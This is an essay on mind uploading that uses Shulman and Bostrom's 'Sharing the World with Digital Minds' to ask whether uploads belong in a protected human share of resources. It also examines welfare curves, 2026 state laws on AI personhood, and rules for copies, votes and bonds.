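| 100 | 26 | 0.13 | 3.8% |
| 900 | 226 | 0.226 | 0.44% |
| 9,900 | 2,476 | 0.248 | 0.04% |

The upload gets very close to the native minds' welfare per unit of computation without losing any of its original mind, because the less efficient human part becomes a tiny fraction of the whole. But almost all the welfare now comes from the new parts. If they merely ran alongside the original mind, that welfare would belong to someone other than the upload. For the upload itself to benefit, the new parts would have to change how it thinks and feels, perhaps by letting it hear far more in a piece of music. The more they did this, the greater the risk that they would change its values as well.

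Bostrom's conditions seem the best available guide to how much an upload could be enlarged and still be the same person. If it had chosen each addition, still loved the same people and could still enjoy what it used to enjoy, it would be hard to argue that the original person no longer existed. The conditions give much less reason to think the person would survive as an upload that had grown a thousandfold and lost interest in everyone it knew. Bostrom and Shulman are more cautious on this point in a later paper, where they cite Agar.

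Whether such a mind would be human is a separate question. Bostrom says that a posthuman could count as human if we use the word broadly enough. If Mira, the upload, had grown to a thousand times her size instead of splitting into ten, she might still be Mira, but many people would call her human only in the sense that she used to be one.

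## Whether resources spent on uploads are part of the human share

Whether Mira still counted as human would matter a great deal if society had set resources aside for humans and she wanted to draw on them. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing everything that an advanced civilisation could use:

- (A) 100% to humans
- (B) 100% to super-beneficiaries
- (C) 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans

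For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, C is about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C may also be "90+%" as desirable as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would make the world so rich. They therefore think it attractive to make A and B less likely and C more likely, whether to hedge against moral error, to respect different moral views, or simply for practical political reasons.

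They don't explain where the 90% comes from. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, David Mathers objects that an enormous economy doesn't by itself make 0.01% of it nearly as good as all of it. He presumes they have diminishing returns in mind, so extra resources do little for people who already live very well. Shulman's later remarks support this reading. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he says that very little would be enough to give everyone alive a very high standard of living, and that people have less selfish use for a billion or a trillion times as much.

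### When 0.01% is nearly as good as everything

Suppose that total wealth grows to 10⁴⁰ times today's while the number of people stays the same, and that each tenfold increase in wealth adds one unit of welfare, starting from zero today. If humans get everything, they gain 40 units. If they get 0.01%, their wealth is 10³⁶ times today's and they gain 36 units, or 90% as much. These figures are illustrative, but how much welfare humans gain from a small share depends strongly on how welfare rises with wealth.

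| How human welfare grows with resources | What C is worth to humans, compared with A |
|---|---|
| Levels off before humans have used 0.01% | 100% |
| With the logarithm of resources | 90% |
| With the square root of resources | 1% |
| In proportion to resources | 0.01% |

So C is nearly as good as A only if human welfare saturates or nearly does. Even a logarithmic curve gives 90% only because 10⁴⁰ is so large. On that curve, moving from A to C always lowers human welfare by four units, so if wealth grows by *W* factors of ten, humans keep 1 − 4/*W* of what they could have had. Shulman puts present human energy use at around 10¹³ watts, and his figures imply that the Sun's total output is about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If wealth grew in proportion to energy and humanity never left the solar system, *W* would be 13.6 and C would be worth only 71% of A. With the energy of 10²² stars like the Sun,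 C would be worth 89% of A.

For biological people, welfare could quite plausibly flatten faster than a logarithm as resources grow, because they can't live through more than 24 hours in a day. An upload could run faster and, once its surroundings are good enough, spend its remaining resources on more hours of life. If those hours stay equally good, its welfare rises in proportion to its resources. A maximum speed wouldn't change this much, because an upload could save what it couldn't use this year and live longer. For such an upload, C is worth a ten-thousandth of A.

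This would also change which gambles people should accept. Suppose the alternative to C is a struggle in which humans end up with either everything or nothing. On the logarithmic figures, people who want the most expected welfare should prefer C unless their chance of winning is above 90%. With proportional returns, they should fight even if their chance is only one in a thousand. People who haven't uploaded yet have the same reason to gamble if they expect to upload and think the returns will be proportional.

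### Replies on behalf of a small share

One reply is that 0.01% would still be an enormous amount. If eight billion people shared 0.01% of the Sun's output, each would get 5 trillion watts, about half of Shulman's figure for all human energy use today. A human brain runs on 20 watts. If hardware became as efficient as a brain, but an upload needed 10,000 times as much computation as a native mind of equal ability, each person's share could run 25 million uploads at human speed.

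An upload that tired of life after 10,000 good years could therefore get all of them from about three and a half hours' worth of its portion, and giving it the whole Sun would not increase its welfare further. This reply is strong if an upload has a finite saturation point, even one very high by biological standards. It fails only for an upload that could go on benefiting almost without limit, and there is little evidence that a human mind could do this.

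People may also not want to expand endlessly. Shulman points out that nobody could visit the most distant galaxies and come back, so decisions about them would mostly reflect other concerns, such as beauty, the environment, having many descendants, or making the world better from an impartial point of view. Some of these concerns make C easier to accept. Someone who wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible loses very little when the galaxies go to super-beneficiaries. But the wish for many descendants has no natural limit, and someone who wanted as many copies of themselves as possible would value resources almost exactly in proportion to their amount.

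The most important reply is that the bargain may not rest on welfare. If resources went wherever they produced the most welfare, humans would get nothing, and uploads would get nothing either unless they could match the best native minds. Shulman and Bostrom defend a protected share for humans as a wise compromise under moral uncertainty and a way to avoid conflict. They compare it to the common view that societies may protect minorities with expensive needs, and their examples include the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Societies don't decide how much to spend on the elderly by asking how much they could absorb. If the human share has a similar basis, an upload's portion shouldn't depend on how much it could benefit from more resources or how efficiently it turns them into welfare.

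I think this reply successfully defends C's fairness, but not the 90% figure. C might be fair to uploads and still leave them with a tiny fraction of what they could have enjoyed.

### Larger guarantees in the "Propositions"

Bostrom and Shulman repeat the three policies in their later list of propositions and add three minimum levels for humanity. They call the cases for these minimums plausible "but decreasingly strong". First, everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life, including "posthuman" options. Second, everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. Third, incumbent humanity should control a significant fraction of all resources, for example 10%, broadly distributed.

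The table shows what the two numerical guarantees and policy C would mean for eight billion people, assuming the same illustrative growth in wealth as before.

| Guarantee | Share of all resources | Each person's portion, in quadrillionths | Value compared with A, logarithmic | Value compared with A, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quadrillionth each | 0.0008% | 1 | 87% | 0.0008% |
| Policy C | 0.01% | 12.5 | 90% | 0.01% |
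| 10% for incumbent humanity | 10% | 12,500 | 97.5% | 10% |

On the logarithmic figures, moving from C to 10% hardly matters to humans but reduces total welfare by almost a tenth. An upload whose welfare rises in proportion to its resources would be a thousand times better off. So if many people are going to upload, the case for a share nearer 10% is stronger, though this depends on how close to proportional their returns are.

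Bostrom and Shulman don't say whether "everybody" includes uploads. But they list faster thought after uploading among the ways human living standards could rise, which suggests that they still count an uploaded person as a beneficiary. They even consider including the dead, who might benefit from having their wishes carried out or from "more or less accurate replicas". They think it very plausible that past generations should get at least some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation.

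### Who would draw on the share

Four criteria could determine who draws on the human share: biology, descent from a living person, human psychology, and legal standing. They lead to different conclusions about Mira as an unmodified upload, her thousandth copy, and a version of her that has grown a thousandfold and lost interest in everyone she knew.

| Criterion | Unmodified upload | Thousandth copy | Heavily altered upload |
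|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | No | No | No |
| Descent from a living person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human psychology | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Legal standing (Tennessee, 2026) | No | No | No |

The best argument for a biological criterion is that humans need more resources to survive, but this argument also supports including uploads. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that humans require "stable favouritism", because the resources that keep one human in food, air and water could presumably sustain many more AI minds. Mira doesn't eat or breathe, but emulation overhead could mean she needs far more computation than a native mind that does the same work. Shulman and Bostrom warn that competition could push wages below what humans "(and obsolete digital minds)" need to survive, and an upload might be obsolete from the start.

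A biological criterion also gives strange results in edge cases. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an essay in the California Law Review, observes that states denying AI legal personhood have also adopted laws declaring embryos to be people. If only species membership mattered, an embryo that had never had an experience would receive a portion, while Mira, who has all the memories of a human life, would lose hers. If surgeons replaced 1% of a patient's brain each month, the patient would also lose their portion at some point, and it is hard to see which month that should be.

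A criterion of human psychology fits better with the non-discrimination principles, since Mira works as her biological brain did. But engineers could build any number of native minds with human psychology, and the share would then go mostly to whoever built the most. The criterion would also penalise Mira for changing. Bostrom and Shulman's first guarantee includes posthuman options, and it would be odd to offer people these options and then cut off their support for taking them.

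Shulman and Bostrom discuss a related idea, that communities may favour those who share their social lives. Those favoured would include Mira if her family still thought of her as one of them, but also native minds that worked as advisers or assistants. Shulman and Bostrom note that people may have closer ties to such minds than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

Descent from a living person seems the most promising criterion. Everyone alive when the shares are fixed would receive a portion and keep it if they uploaded, so nobody would have to measure how human Mira still is. This fits the phrase "incumbent humanity" and Shulman's suggestion of giving the existing human population pensions or an endowment that no later government could tax away.

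Counting uploads in the human share requires a strict account of descent. Shulman expects people to train AI companions on photographs, videos and interviews so that they closely imitate a lost relative. Such a companion draws heavily on one person, but every language model also draws heavily on the people whose writing it learned from. Limiting descent to minds that reproduce the workings of a particular person's brain would exclude both companions and language models. A heavily altered upload would still qualify, which may be too generous if nothing of the original person is left. The other beneficiaries lose nothing, though, as long as the upload keeps only the one portion it started with.

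### What existing laws would decide

Several legislatures have begun to define who can be a person, and so who can own resources. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) counts 12 US states where legislators have since 2022 introduced bills to exclude AI from personhood or consciousness. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs.

Tennessee's law, from April 2026, is the clearest about uploads, apparently by accident. According to the summary in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), the word "person" in the state's code doesn't cover AI, algorithms, software programs, hardware or machines of any kind. An upload is by definition a software program, however human it is. The version in the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025) also defined a natural person as "an individual living member of the species, homo sapiens", which would have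 excluded uploads too. However, the summary of the enacted law mentions only the definition of "person".

Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists AI chief executives, chatbots standing for election and deaths linked to AI companions as the sponsors' reasons for the law. None of these involves uploaded humans, so the law is weak evidence of what legislators would decide about them.

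The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further. It defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions" and produce outputs by computational methods, which would almost certainly include an upload. The bill would declare the upload nonsentient, bar it from marrying or owning property, and attribute its assets to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. If Mira uploaded in Ohio and the scan destroyed her brain, her heirs would presumably inherit her house, and anything she earned afterwards would belong to the company that ran her.

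*Ohio House Bill 469*, an analysis of the bill of that name, raises the question of what would happen to a digital mind whose creator had died. This could be quite common for uploads. If Mira had arranged and run her own emulation, the person responsible for it might be the biological Mira, who no longer exists. The bill was still in a House committee in August 2026, according to the Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*.

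Other laws are harder to apply. The Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*, in force since May 2024, bars governmental entities from recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, an inanimate object, a plant, a nonhuman animal or "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being". A lawyer for Mira could argue that her intelligence isn't artificial, because nobody designed it, and that she is a human being in a new form. The state could answer that she is a program running on an inanimate object. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September 2026 to confirm that AI cannot be a person.

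Legislatures can repeal such laws, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) goes too far in objecting that every one of them closes the question permanently. Alexander and Caviola say more cautiously that these laws can be difficult to undo, and that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood in the meantime.

There may also be ways around them. Corporations still count as persons in Tennessee, so a company could hold Mira's wealth and pay for her computation. Alexander and Caviola note that the enacted laws don't address whether non-persons can run corporations, so she might even run the company herself. Ohio's bill would prevent that by barring AI systems from serving as directors or officers.

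Legal standing can settle a dispute about the share, but legislators still need other grounds for deciding how to settle it. Shulman predicts that uploads would fight any exclusion. He told his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that if Wiblin became software, Wiblin would still think he had a claim to moral and political equality and would demand it just as he would now. The first uploads might also have rich friends and living relatives to support them, which native minds would lack.

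### Whether copies split a portion or each claim one

None of the four criteria distinguishes Mira's first copy from her thousandth, so a society that included uploads in the human share would need a separate rule about how much each copy receives.

Suppose every copy can claim a full portion of a fixed human share. If one person in a thousand uploads and makes a million copies, there are 8 trillion copies and about 8 billion other people. Everyone's portion shrinks about a thousandfold, and the copies hold 99.9% of the share. With the logarithmic figures, each person who made no copies would still keep 82.5% of the best outcome, but nothing would prevent further copying, which would shrink their portion again.

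Shulman considers a universal basic income that AIs can also claim. AIs that spend their income on replicating become a growing part of the population, and the payment falls until it covers only the smallest and cheapest mind that qualifies. Limiting the income to humans and uploads wouldn't prevent this. Uploads may be expensive to run at human speed, but they can slow down. If an upload needed 200,000 watts to run at human speed, running 2,000 times slower would take only 100 watts for computation, about as much as a human body uses. It could reduce its expenses further by running even slower, until memory became the main expense. Uploads could therefore survive on payments too small to feed a biological person.

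Mathers doubts that fairness requires equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits only to some citizens, and few people consider this unfair to the rest. A government could similarly pay biological humans more because they need more to survive. This is a good answer to the claim that non-discrimination would force human incomes below subsistence, but it doesn't address the number of claimants. Disability benefits are affordable partly because nobody can quickly create large numbers of disabled people to collect them. If each new copy has even a small need that the state must meet, total spending still has no limit.

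If copies split their original's portion instead, Mira's thousand copies each get a thousandth of it, and nobody else's portion shrinks. Splitting it loses little welfare, because a portion produces the same total whether one upload uses it or a thousand do, as long as each hour remains equally good. Mira would also have no financial reason to make copies just to enlarge her claim.

The thousandth copy might still complain that it didn't choose to be one of a thousand and that, if it is a separate person, it starts life with a thousandth of what other people have. Children in large families also split an inheritance, but they usually have other means of support. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a remedy by asking what would happen if people could make a baby every few minutes from garden debris in a biochemical reactor. They expect that governments would restrict reproduction, perhaps by requiring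 parents to post a bond covering the child's needs or by allocating permits under a quota. If such rules would be acceptable for humans who could reproduce that fast, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

A bond would suit uploads because engineers could estimate in advance how much computation a copy's life would take. If an hour of experience takes 100 units, as in the first example, a century takes about 88 million. Mira could make a copy only after setting aside that much of her portion for it. A quota would limit the number of copies more directly, but it would also stop people who could easily provide for another copy.

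Votes need similar treatment, because a majority of copies could vote to abolish the rule about portions. Alexander and Caviola worry that a single company could create very large numbers of digital persons who can vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who duplicates themselves might have to share one vote with their copies. Bostrom and Shulman add that copies made by illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin. They regard this as compatible with equal moral status, since it would remove the incentive to make the copies.

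Some of the guarantees in the "Propositions" are more vulnerable to copying than others. If incumbent humanity has a fixed 10%, any portion that copies claim comes from other humans' share. But if every person is entitled to a quadrillionth of all resources and every copy counts as a person, a quadrillion copies would be entitled to everything, leaving nothing for native minds. That guarantee makes sense only if a person and all their copies count as one person.

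Speed could have the same effect as copying. If each person received a fixed income from the human share for every subjective year, an upload running at 1,000 times human speed could collect a thousand years' income in one calendar year. Paying per calendar year, or giving each person a single endowment to spend as fast or as slowly as they liked, would avoid this. Mira could then use her portion for a long life, a fast one or a thousand short ones, without making the share larger than if she had never uploaded.
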